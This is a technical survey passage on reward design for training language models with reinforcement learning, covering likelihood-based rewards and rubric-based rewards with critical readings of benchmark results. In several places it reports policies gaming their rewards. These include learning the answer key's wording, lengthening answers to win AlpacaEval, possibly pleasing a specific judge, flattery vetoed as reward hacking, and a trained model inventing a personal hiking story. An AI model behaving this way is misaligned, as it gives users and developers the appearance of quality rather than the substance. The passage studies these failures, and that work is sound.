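All of those benchmarks have short answers. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) also compared the rewards on long answers. They trained two three-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, on four datasets. Two of these, MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000), contain mathematics problems with short, checkable answers. The other two, Alpaca (everyday instructions with responses) and NuminaProof (theorems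 with written proofs), have about 50,000 examples each and mostly long reference answers.

The rewards were probability, mean token probability, log-probability, log-probability divided by answer length, and JEPO. The baselines were SFT on the reference answers without chain of thought and, for the mathematics problems only, reinforcement learning with an exact-match checker.

On short answers, the three rewards led to similar accuracy. Llama initially solved 17.1% of the MATH test when it always took its most probable next token. That rose to 42.7% with the exact-match checker, 43.3% with log-probability and 44.2% with probability. Qwen rose from 21.2% to 55.9%, 56.8% and 56.5%, respectively. SFT without reasoning left both models slightly below their initial scores, so the chain of thought clearly helped here.

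Kwiatkowski and colleagues write that every likelihood reward outperformed the checker with 32 rollouts per question, but for Qwen on DeepScaleR, log-probability scored 37.9% and the checker 38.3%. With four rollouts per question, log-probability scored lower than the checker in three of the four combinations of model and dataset. Each figure averages only two runs, and the checker accepted only exact string matches, which makes it a weak baseline. The results can fairly be read as a tie.

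The ranking changes if the model samples its answers according to their probabilities. On MATH, Llama then scored 34.7% after log-probability training and 41.4% after training with the checker, and Qwen scored 44.2% and 55.4%. A small example shows why. Two policies each give the right answer the highest probability on 7 questions out of 10, so both score 70% if they always take the most probable answer. The bold policy gives its top answer a probability of 0.99 and, when that answer is wrong, gives the right one 0.001. The cautious policy gives its top answer 0.7 and, when that answer is wrong, gives the right one 0.1. The bold policy has the higher average probability of being right, 0.69 against 0.52, but the cautious one has the higher average log-probability, −0.94 against −2.08. Training on log-probability therefore produces models that hedge, which is useful if somebody wants to know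 how sure the model is but lowers accuracy when the model samples its answers.

No checker exists for the long answers, so the study measured only how well each trained model predicted the reference text. The table gives this as perplexity, where lower is better. The last column shows the average chain-of-thought length before and after training on log-probability, including about five tokens of formatting.

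| Model and dataset | Before training | Probability | Mean token probability | Log-probability | JEPO | SFT | Tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NuminaProof | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.05 | 3.04 | 3.04 | 3.04 | 474 → 9 |
| Qwen, NuminaProof | 3.27 | 3.27 | 2.78 | 2.77 | 2.78 | 2.77 | 226 → 5 |
| Llama, Alpaca | 3.85 | 4.84 | 2.59 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.56 | 134 → 14 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 4.04 | 3.66 | 2.46 | 2.44 | 2.45 | 2.44 | 84 → 17 |

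Using the reference answer's probability as the reward failed, as expected from the arithmetic. Log-probability matched SFT, and the paper concludes that it is the only kind of reward that performs well in every setting. The table supports a weaker claim, because JEPO did equally well and the mean token probability came within 0.03 of SFT. The mean's weakness is clearer on short answers, where models trained with it predicted the reference text worse than SFT models did in three of four cases.

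### Where the reasoning went

The last column shows the study's most important result. On long answers, training on log-probability almost eliminated the chain of thought, which never recovered. On the mathematics problems, the chain of thought also shortened at first but later recovered.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues traced the start of the collapse to the untrained models, which predicted the reference answer better directly after the question than after a chain of thought. They also generated 1,000 chains of thought for each of 100 problems and found that longer chains for the same problem tended to go with a lower log-probability for the answer. Each rollout is compared only with others on the same question, so the first updates favored shorter chains. The SFT term in the log-probability gradient has a fixed weight of 1, so the policy keeps learning to reproduce the reference text however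 short its chain of thought becomes.

Attempts to prevent the collapse didn't improve the results. A stronger KL penalty and a penalty on chains shorter than a set length both preserved the reasoning, but they made the model worse at predicting the answers. The researchers then warm-started the Llama model by training it to write the reference proofs after its own chains of thought. Its reasoning settled at 100 to 200 tokens but had no measurable benefit, since its predictions still only matched SFT's.

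They suggest that a long chain of thought takes more training to improve because it is harder to work out which of its many tokens helped. They also suggest that a long answer lets the model reason internally as it writes. A simpler reason may be that, when the program scores a reference proof, the model predicts each token from all the earlier lines of the proof as well as its own sketch. Those lines are correct reasoning by someone who knew where the argument was going, and a 3-billion-parameter model's sketch probably adds little to them.

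This weakens the claim that a likelihood reward teaches models to reason about tasks without a checker. A model that writes nine tokens before its answer, most of them formatting, isn't reasoning in any visible way. On proofs and everyday instructions, it learned to imitate reference answers, using more compute than SFT. The evidence that models learned to reason comes from math problems with short answers, where a checker worked about as well.

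The result may not be final. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that Tang and colleagues, who introduced JEPO in 2025, saw it overtake SFT on long answers after training for roughly ten times as long with larger batches. Perplexity also favors SFT, which minimizes almost the same quantity directly, and a model that found a different valid proof would score worse on it. Nobody in this study graded the proofs, so some training runs could have improved them in ways the reference text doesn't reflect. Researchers have also tried likelihood rewards on story continuation, where the text to predict is a real author's.

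### Correct answers in other words

The same dependence on one wording is a problem for short answers. Suppose the reference answer is "myocardial infarction" and a rollout correctly concludes that the patient is having a heart attack. The policy will probably write "heart attack", so the reference answer gets a low probability and the correct reasoning gets a low reward. VeriFree's equivalence to exact match is a drawback here, because exact match is even stricter than the rule-based checkers that reject many correct answers.

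How much damage this does depends on the formula. For simplicity, the table below assumes that each word of "myocardial infarction" is one token and that the second word has a probability of 0.99 given the first. The probabilities of the first word are invented.

| The reasoning concludes | First word | Probability | Mean token probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myocardial infarction | 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.95 | −0.1 |
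| Heart attack | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.52 | −3.0 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.50 | −6.9 |

When the reference answer is "myocardial infarction", plain probability scores "heart attack" almost as low as a wrong diagnosis. Averaging the token probabilities raises the score for "heart attack" to 0.52, but it also raises the wrong diagnosis to 0.50, because "infarction" follows "myocardial" whatever the reasoning was. Log-probability puts "heart attack" about halfway between the wrong diagnosis and the reference wording. Under all three rewards, a policy can raise its score by learning the answer key's vocabulary without getting better at diagnosis.

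Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, argue that such rewards make models overfit to the reference, and they add a bonus for departing from it. Let r(a*) be the mean token probability of the reference answer after some reasoning, and r(a) that of the answer the policy actually wrote. When the policy's answer is the less probable of the two, the gap Δ = r(a*) − r(a) is positive, and the reward becomes

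α · r(a*) + β · Δ, provided that Δ is no larger than r(a*) / γ

where α, β and γ are constants. If the gap exceeds that limit, the bonus disappears. The idea is that if one piece of reasoning makes both answers likely, they probably mean the same thing. But a policy that wavers between 13 and 14 also finds both answers likely, and nothing in the formula checks their meaning.

Huang and colleagues found direct evidence that DARL makes a model less dependent on the wording of the reference answer. They had a language model rephrase the reference answers, confirmed a sample of 2,000 by hand, and found that DARL's policy gave the rephrased answers a higher probability than RLPR's did. The evidence for better reasoning is weak. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 51.3 on six benchmarks with DARL and 50.0 with RLPR, but nearly all of that difference comes from one 30-problem mathematics exam, on which it scored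 23.3% with DARL and 16.3% with RLPR. Without that exam, the averages are 56.9 and 56.7. Huang and colleagues report larger gains elsewhere, of about 12 points in both logic and programming and 3 in writing.

*GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) addresses a different weakness, that every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. It starts from the log-probability reward, then shifts credit toward reasoning tokens that become more likely when the prompt also contains the reference answer. Limits on the adjustment keep it from turning a good rollout's advantage negative. On four general-knowledge benchmarks, a right-or-wrong reward averaged 34.6%, the log-probability reward alone averaged 36.4%, and adding the credit adjustment raised the average to 37.0%. The adjustment doesn't help with paraphrases, and it may even favor the reference answer's own terms, since seeing the answer makes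 those terms more likely.

The most direct answer to the problem comes from Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*. Their method lets the policy write its own answer, a, and asks how probable the reference answer is after the kind of reasoning that leads to a. It estimates this from the pieces of reasoning z₁ to z_M already sampled for the question:

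reward of a = Σⱼ π(a | x, zⱼ) · π(a* | x, zⱼ) / Σⱼ π(a | x, zⱼ)

This is an average of the reference answer's probability across rollouts, with more weight on reasoning that makes the answer *a* likely. Suppose the reference answer is "myocardial infarction". One rollout's reasoning gives it a probability of 0.3 and "heart attack" 0.6, while another's points to an embolism and gives each of them 0.001. "Heart attack" then scores (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.001 × 0.001) / 0.601, or 0.30. "Myocardial infarction" also scores 0.30, so the synonym is no longer at a disadvantage. If "pulmonary embolism" has a probability of 0.01 after the first rollout's reasoning and 0.9 after the second's, it scores 0.004.

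In a real example, the question was whether quantum physics is deterministic and the reference answer was "No". The policy gave 16 answers in ten different wordings, such as "No, quantum physics is not deterministic", and all 16 earned a positive reward.

The method detects whether answers arise from similar reasoning, which doesn't always mean they agree. On a counting problem whose answer was 14, the policy's answer of 13 received a reward of 0.31, while 94 received almost nothing. Xiao and colleagues present this as sensible partial credit for a close number, but 13 would be wrong in an exam. Its reward probably reflects how easily the same reasoning can produce an off-by-one error.

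They also prove that the average reward equals the average exact-match reward. If training accounted for how the reward itself changes with the policy, it would therefore push the policy in the same direction as exact match, including the penalty for paraphrases. The method tolerates other wordings only because it treats the reward as a fixed number during each update.

The reward scored higher than four alternatives in Xiao and colleagues' own tests. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 50,000 university-level questions outside mathematics and averaged its scores on six benchmarks, four in mathematics and two multiple-choice tests across many subjects. The average was 48.7 with the new reward, 47.7 with the *General-Reasoner* verifier, 47.6 with the rule-based reward, 46.5 with exact match and 44.9 with VeriFree. Averaging the new reward with the rule-based one gave 49.0.

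Dropping the verifier saved little or no training time. On four H100 graphics processors, training took 57.5 hours with the verifier, 58.7 with VeriFree, and 67.4 with the new reward using 16 pieces of reasoning per question. With only four pieces per question, the new reward took 55.6 hours and still scored 48.0.

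## How does a rubric become a reward?

A rubric lists only the parts of a reference answer that matter, as criteria that a response can meet in any words, whereas a likelihood reward depends on the answer's wording. A language model checks the response against the criteria, and its verdicts become the reward.

### How HealthBench grades an answer

Researchers first used such rubrics to test models. The best-known example is HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it. Physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria, nearly ten per conversation. Wolfe explains that each criterion describes something a response to that particular conversation should include or avoid, and is weighted by importance. A language model then marks each criterion as met or not met.

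Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, also had a model judge responses against written principles, but it applied the same principles to every prompt (Shan and Shao, *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, 2026).

### From verdicts to one number

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned HealthBench's way of grading into a training reward. They collected about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 science prompts with reference answers. An OpenAI model read each prompt with its reference answer and wrote a rubric. It was told to write 7 to 20 criteria per rubric, and it averaged 7.5. It labelled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall (a common mistake to avoid).

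One medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is only about 150, because correcting acidosis too quickly is dangerous. One Essential criterion requires the formula and another requires the lower dose. An Important criterion requires an explanation of why the first dose should be only a partial correction, which a program comparing final numbers would not check.

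During training, a judge decides whether the response meets each criterion. Let cⱼ be 1 if it meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and let wⱼ be the weight of that criterion. For a rubric with k criteria, the reward is

r = (w₁c₁ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k)

Gunjal and colleagues add up the weights of the criteria a response meets and divide by the total weight, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1 however long the rubric is. They call this explicit aggregation. They set the weights by hand at 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. They say the pitfalls are worded positively, as in "the response avoids misinformation", so a response earns the 0.9 by not making the mistake.

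If the rubric has a single criterion with a weight of 1, and a program checks whether the answer matches the key, the formula gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The arithmetic of RLVR is therefore a special case of rubric training, but most rubric criteria need a model to check them. For some criteria, *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) reduces this dependence by having the model only extract the relevant value and a program score it.

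One advantage of a rubric over a single right-or-wrong mark is that it can give partial credit. Even when no rollout in a group is fully correct, the closest one can still score higher than the rest, which gives GRPO a training signal.

### Different failures with the same reward

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has crushing chest pain. The rubric for grading the response has two Essential criteria, that the response tells him to call an ambulance and that it says he may be having a heart attack. The Important criterion is that the response advises him on what to do while he waits, and the Optional one is that it acknowledges that he is frightened. The Pitfall criterion is that the response does not suggest he drive himself to hospital. The weights of these five criteria add up to 3.9.

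A response that does everything except mention the ambulance scores 2.9/3.9, or 0.74, even though that omission could kill him. A response that mentions the ambulance but leaves out the advice on waiting (0.7 points) and the acknowledgement of his fear (0.3 points) gets the same score.

If these two responses are in a group of four with a perfect response, which scores 1, and one that misses both Essential criteria, which scores 0.49, the average is 0.74. GRPO then gives these two an advantage of zero, so it doesn't discourage the policy from leaving out the ambulance. A response that meets every other criterion but tells the man to drive himself scores slightly higher than these two, at 0.77. A flat refusal to help scores 0.23 because it avoids that mistake.

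Other weights would break this tie, but in any weighted sum, enough minor points can make up for a major one unless the major one outweighs all of them together.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, make the same objection to summing points, and add that fixed weights don't reflect how well a criterion separates the current rollouts. They borrow a model from educational testing, in which a response of quality θ meets a criterion with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))). Here b is the criterion's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of meeting it rises with quality. A second model predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and the reward comes from the value of θ that best fits the verdicts.

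In the standard form of this model, the estimate of quality still depends on a sum of the verdicts, weighted by the criteria's discriminations, so ties remain possible. The method also assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality, which seems doubtful for criteria as different as calling an ambulance and comforting someone.

The method in *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) sorts criteria by the capability they test, instead of assuming they all measure a single quality, and tries to preserve progress on each capability during training. On science questions, the trained policy scored up to 7.43 points higher than the untrained policy and up to 7.60 points higher than baselines that ignored this structure. If both maximums cover the same set of tests, at least one baseline must have scored slightly below the untrained policy.

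### Letting the judge weigh the criteria

Gunjal and colleagues also tried implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the whole rubric with its labels and gives the response one score from 1 to 10. The training program rescales that score to between 0 and 1. The judge can treat a response's failure to mention an ambulance as disqualifying, even without a formula that requires it.

The implicit version also requires fewer verdicts from the judge. With 16 rollouts and 7.5 criteria, it takes 16 per prompt, while judging each criterion separately takes about 120. But a score of 6 doesn't show which criteria the response failed or how the judge weighed them. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results overall from the implicit version and describe fixed sums as more interpretable but potentially brittle.

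### How much of the gain comes from the rubric

In their main experiments, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, using 16 rollouts per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the simplest baseline, the same judge rated each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In the version published at the ICLR conference, they report that the best rubric method beat such baselines by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. These are relative gains, so 7% would raise a score of 35% to about 37.5%.

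The HealthBench result deserves some caution because GPT-4o-mini graded the responses in both training and testing, and the policy may have learned to write what that particular model scores highly. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so the smaller gain there is better evidence that the policy improved.

In another baseline, the judge compared the response with a reference answer. Rubrics beat this baseline by a much smaller margin. Rubrics written for each question also did better than a fixed list of four general criteria, such as being concise and free of factual errors.

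Another experiment separated the effect of the rubric from the effect of the reference answer. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others. The rubric runs in this table used implicit aggregation.

| What the policy learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on the reference answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score, no rubric or reference | 23.9% |
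| Judge's score against the reference | 31.7% |
| Rubric a model wrote without the reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric a model wrote from the reference | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a good reference answer accounted for 7.8 of the 12 points between the second row and the last, and turning that answer into a rubric added the other 4.2. Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer scored only 0.3 points higher than direct comparison with one. That gap is too small to support Gunjal and colleagues' claim that this method, the weakest of the rubric methods, is significantly better than scoring against a reference answer. Its main advantage is that it reaches about the same score when nobody has written a good answer. Surprisingly, the physicians' own rubrics did no better than a model's, even though physicians also wrote the criteria for the test.

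The weights mattered less than the worked example might suggest. In a separate comparison, a full rubric scored 37.2%, the same rubric without labels scored 38.8%, and the Essential criteria alone scored 34.9%. The table above lists 35.9% for what appears to be the same full-rubric recipe, so differences of a point or two may be chance. The labels may add little because a judge that reads the whole rubric can presumably infer that calling an ambulance matters more than expressing sympathy.

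Removing the pitfalls made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that this is because models are poor at predicting each other's mistakes. The wording of the pitfalls may also be a reason. In the bicarbonate rubric, the pitfall is that the response "does not mention" the risks of rapid correction. A judge that read this literally and gave it a positive weight would reward the response for omitting the warning.

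Rubrics helped the weakest judge most. When the judge was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the trained policy scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without. When the judge was the 14-billion-parameter version, the policy scored 25.0% with rubrics and 24.9% without.

### Checklists compared with reward models

Around the same time, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared rubrics with preference models. The researchers had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each of 130,000 requests that people had sent to chatbots, and give each question an importance from 0 to 100. The same model then scored each response on every question 25 times, from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the scores. When a program could test an item, such as whether a sentence contains the word "dense", they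 averaged the program's verdict with the model's score.

Before training began, the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two responses to each request. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on any one item, and labelled the response with the higher weighted score as the better one. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better response in each pair. Unlike in a loop like GRPO's, the policy never received feedback on new attempts as it improved.

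This conversion discards information. As *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, a preference records which of two responses scored higher on the rubric, but not which criteria either one met. The conversion does allow a fair comparison, because the researchers could train in the same way on pairs labelled by other graders. These included Skywork, a leading preference model with 27 billion parameters, and the 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist.

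InFoBench and FollowBench measure how well a model satisfies the constraints in a request. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a judge prefers the model's responses to those of a version of GPT-4.

| Source of the labels | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Judge without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
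| Skywork | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Judge with a checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

On a fifth benchmark, IFEval, which tests constraints that a program can check, the checklist raised the average from 77.3 to 78.6, while the other two graders lowered it. Only the checklist improved every score. But the paper's title overstates the result, since Skywork did far better on AlpacaEval and slightly better on Arena-Hard. Checklists seem to work best when the request states what the user wants. A preference model may reward qualities that users like but don't ask for, or it may just favor the same qualities as the judges that grade these benchmarks.

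Comparing the second and last rows is more informative, because both used the same judge. When a user asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting, the judge without a checklist gave 100 both to a correct translation and to one that broke off into fragments of code and Chinese. With the checklist, it gave them 95.2 and 0.

The grading took 92 hours on eight H100 GPUs, while each training run took about three hours. Sampling each score three times instead of 25 cut the grading to 32 hours, but the gains on FollowBench became less consistent.

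Small runs now cost very little. *Autorubric* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 50 steps on about 320 prompts, each with about seven expert-written criteria, for $12 in judging fees. The average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the prompts, then declined. On 81 other prompts, the number of responses meeting every criterion rose from 21 to 30. Average response length fell by a third, so the policy wasn't gaining points by writing more.

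### A bank of 10,000 rubrics

*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) applies rubrics to creative writing and emotional conversation. Its system, Rubicon, uses more than 10,000 rubrics written by people, models, or both together. A rubric can apply to a single prompt or to a whole type of task. Each criterion can have several score levels, such as 1 to 5, which suit qualities like tone better than a yes or no.

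Rubicon also adds vetoes to the weighted sum. A veto sets the whole reward to zero if the response fails a critical criterion. In the chest-pain example, a veto on the ambulance criterion would cut the reward of the response that leaves out the ambulance from 0.74 to 0. In the same group of four, that response's advantage would fall from 0 to −0.98, while the response that omitted only the advice and the sympathy would have an advantage of 0.69. One of Rubicon's own vetoes applies to responses that flatter the user or praise themselves, which is a form of reward hacking. Another technique, saturation, gives less and less extra credit for doing better on a criterion the response already meets well.

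The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on just over 5,000 prompts, excluding those on which its responses scored very high or very low. Its average on seven benchmarks rose from 65.3 to 70.5, compared with 68.1 for the much larger DeepSeek-V3. The largest gain, 13 points, was on Judgemark, which tests how well a model grades creative writing. Its scores on the other six rose by 3.9 points on average.

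Huang and colleagues say that the training preserved the model's general and reasoning abilities. The average over five reasoning tests stayed almost level, but the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 63.8 to 59.4, and GPQA-Diamond from 63.0 to 60.4. A gain of 4.2 points on a mathematics exam with only 30 problems offset much of the loss in the average.

It isn't clear how much the size of the rubric bank contributed. Huang and colleagues found that adding rubrics indiscriminately brought only marginal gains. Their main comparison is with the model before training, so it can't separate the effect of the bank from that of the vetoes or the choice of prompts. They found that training only on creative and empathetic tasks lowered the model's IFEval score by 5.9 points, so they taught instruction-following first and creative work in a second stage.

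One of their sample outputs shows how much a rubric's omissions matter. The rubric calls for a plain narrative in short, simple sentences, with restrained emotion and concrete details. Asked when it had felt most alive, the original model replied that it doesn't have personal experiences. The trained model described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps in ornate prose full of similes. That style hardly fits the rubric, and none of its criteria covered whether the story was true.

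## Where do good rubrics come from?

A rubric can only reward what its writer thought to include, so the writer has to know what a good answer contains and anticipate how the policy will fall short of it. An expert can rely on knowledge of the subject. A language model can use a reference answer or retrieved documents, though it may have only the prompt. Neither has seen the answers the policy will give after several hundred training steps, so some researchers also add criteria during training.

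### What expert writers add

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas et al., 2026) describes how experts write rubrics for Surge AI, a company that sells training data. An expert writes a demanding prompt (such as a scheduling problem with many constraints) and a reference response, then lists 10 to 40 criteria. A second expert reviews the work, and a senior reviewer settles disagreements.

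The writers also test each criterion on the judge. They grade a response by hand and check that the judge gives the same verdict. Then they edit the response so that the correct verdict changes, and check that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge marked the phrase "his heart" as a violation. The writers fixed this by defining alliteration as the repetition of stressed consonants at the start of words.

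Training on about 900 of these prompts raised the share of criteria that Qwen3-4B met on held-out prompts from 57.9% to 73.4%. A model about sixty times larger, without this training, met 73.9%. The small model also gained 8.4 and 10.1 points on two instruction-following tests from other groups. But this was a single run, and the researchers didn't train a second model on the same prompts with model-written rubrics, so the results show that expert rubrics work but not that experts had to write them.

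Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, made that comparison at Scale AI, another data company. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 everyday prompts, using rubrics from either human annotators or OpenAI's o3-mini. Length-controlled AlpacaEval corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers.

| Source of the reward | Held-out prompts with human rubrics | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
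|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| o3-mini's score, no rubric | 58.8 | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 |
| o3-mini's rubrics | 58.8 | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 |
| Human rubrics | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |

The human rubrics' large advantage on AlpacaEval disappears after correcting for length, as does the gain from training. The policy seems to have raised its score mainly by writing longer responses. The human rubrics' lead on the held-out prompts is also hard to interpret, because people wrote the rubrics for that test too. In a separate experiment on science and mathematics prompts, the policy scored 36.2% on GPQA-Diamond with human rubrics and 36.6% with o3-mini's.

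This fits what Gunjal and colleagues found earlier, that a model given a good reference answer could write rubrics at least as useful for training as the physicians' own. Expert knowledge matters, but a reference answer may contain enough of it.

However, Mehta and colleagues cite a study, RubricBench, which found that human rubrics were about 27 points more accurate than model-written ones with the same judge. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that question-specific human rubrics picked out the better response more accurately than coarser human rubrics did. Both results concern grading accuracy, which doesn't guarantee a better policy.

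### RubricHub

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, produced rubrics for about 110,000 prompts without human writers. The prompts cover medicine, science, writing, chat and instruction-following. Each rubric goes through three steps:

1. A model drafts criteria from the prompt, a sample response and a list of principles, such as testing only one thing per criterion. The sample response keeps the draft from becoming too generic.
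2. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, write separate drafts. A model then merges them, removing duplicates and resolving conflicts, so that the rubric doesn't depend on one model's preferences.
3. A model studies two of the highest-scoring responses and adds criteria for whatever makes them exceptional. For example, a rubric that asks whether some code is correct might also ask whether it handles an edge case efficiently.

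The medical and writing rubrics average more than 30 criteria per prompt. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, earned only about 60% of the available score.

Li and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 30,000 responses from GPT-5.1, each the best of six for its prompt according to the rubric. They then ran reinforcement learning separately for each subject area. The model's HealthBench score rose from 22.8 to 69.3, compared with 67.2 for GPT-5. The researchers took GPT-5's score from published reports, so a two-point lead means little. Models trained the same way also beat GPT-5 on four of the seven other benchmarks with scores for both, including one for chat and one for instruction-following. They did worse on both writing benchmarks and much worse on GPQA-Diamond (58.5% against 85.7%). HealthBench probably rewards the thorough coverage that models learn from a rubric with 30 criteria,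 which is less useful on a multiple-choice test like GPQA-Diamond.

Reinforcement learning alone, without the GPT-5.1 responses, reached 66.2 on HealthBench. The next table shows how much each step in writing the rubrics contributed to that result. LLMEval-Med is another medical benchmark.

| How models wrote the rubrics | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 alone, from the prompt | 60.9 | 71.7 |
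| Adding principles and a sample response | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| Adding drafts from other models | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| Adding criteria from the best responses | 66.2 | 79.5 |

Rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote from the prompt alone, without a reference answer, produced 38.1 of the 43.4 points gained on HealthBench with the full process. When Li and colleagues kept the medical questions from Gunjal and colleagues but replaced the rubrics with their own, the HealthBench score rose from 47.7 to 62.1. The new rubrics came from a more elaborate process, but also from newer models, which may explain much of the gain.

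More criteria don't always help. Adding penalties for mistakes lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2, which Li and colleagues attribute to the judge's poor accuracy on negative criteria. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for an open model, uses an average of only 2.7 criteria per conversation in its instruction-following stage. It leaves out qualities that are desirable but not required, because they add noise to the reward and push the policy towards longer answers.

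### Telling excellent answers from good ones

The last step in RubricHub has a theoretical justification. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that reward errors in scoring the best responses do far more damage than errors in scoring bad ones.

In theory, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the true quality of the starting policy's responses is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward uses the same scale but may put the responses in the wrong order. If q(u) is the true quality of responses that receive reward u, the trained policy's average quality is

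∫₀¹ q(u) · exp(u/β) du / [β(exp(1/β) − 1)]

The exponential gives high rewards most of the weight. With β = 0.1, a perfect reward raises average quality from 0.5 to 0.900. A reward that ranks the worse half of the responses in reverse order still reaches 0.898, because the policy rarely produces those responses after training. Reversing the better half instead gives an average of only 0.595.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked for criteria that separate the best responses. They had GPT-4.1 write an initial rubric for each prompt and used the rubric to score responses from stronger models. They then asked GPT-4.1 to revise the rubric so that it distinguished the top two responses, and repeated the process. In one medical example, two strong responses were tied, though only one mentioned urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. GPT-4.1 broke the tie by adding a criterion that required this imaging.

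The quality of the responses used to revise the rubrics affected the results. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 30.0% on HealthBench after training with the initial rubrics. It scored 29.1% when GPT-4.1 had revised them using two responses from a weaker Gemini model, and 31.6% when the two responses came from a stronger Gemini model. Four rounds of revision using strong responses from a variety of models raised the score to 35.1%. In longer runs, policies trained with the initial rubrics peaked early and then got worse, while those trained with the most refined rubrics maintained their performance for much longer.

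The refined rubrics were still poor at the job they were designed for. On pairs of responses from Qwen3-8B, which is much stronger than the base model, the initial rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time. After four rounds with varied responses, agreement rose to 47.9%. Ties counted as errors, which makes these figures look worse than guessing. Four rounds with responses from a single model gave slightly higher agreement, 49.2%, but a weaker policy, so accuracy on these pairs can't fully explain the gains.

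### Adding criteria during training

A rubric written before training can become less useful as the policy changes. Once every rollout for a prompt meets all the criteria, the rubric no longer gives GRPO a training signal for that prompt. The policy may also develop behaviors, good or bad, that the rubric doesn't cover.

Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, where the only criterion is that the response mentions limewater turning milky. A response that meets it gets full marks even if it adds irrelevant chemistry, and gets no extra credit for adding something useful.

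Their method, OnlineRubrics, looks for such differences during training. For each prompt, it pairs eight responses from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. o3-mini reads each pair, identifies differences that the existing rubric misses, and turns them into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, OnlineRubrics adds about eight new criteria to the human-written ones, and the judge uses the full set to calculate the rewards for that step.

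The researchers prove that the error in the policy update is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. The proof assumes that true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, so adding a criterion helps only if it belongs in that sum. In their own example, they want to reward, as a useful addition, the statement that the limewater reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which is false because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky.

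Still, OnlineRubrics improved on human rubrics alone. AlpacaEval scores rose from 46.4 to 54.0 when the comparison responses came from the original model, and to 55.0 when they came from the policy just before the update. Length-controlled scores rose from 28.0 to 31.5 and 30.4, respectively. These smaller gains suggest that the new criteria did more than make responses longer. Writing new criteria from single responses was less effective, with a score of 48.1, or 29.4 with length control.

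*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai et al., 2025) uses a similar method to train an eight-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes research reports with citations. A good report may depend on facts that the rubric writer lacks, so the training program first runs a search on the question and gives the results to GPT-4.1, which writes the initial criteria.

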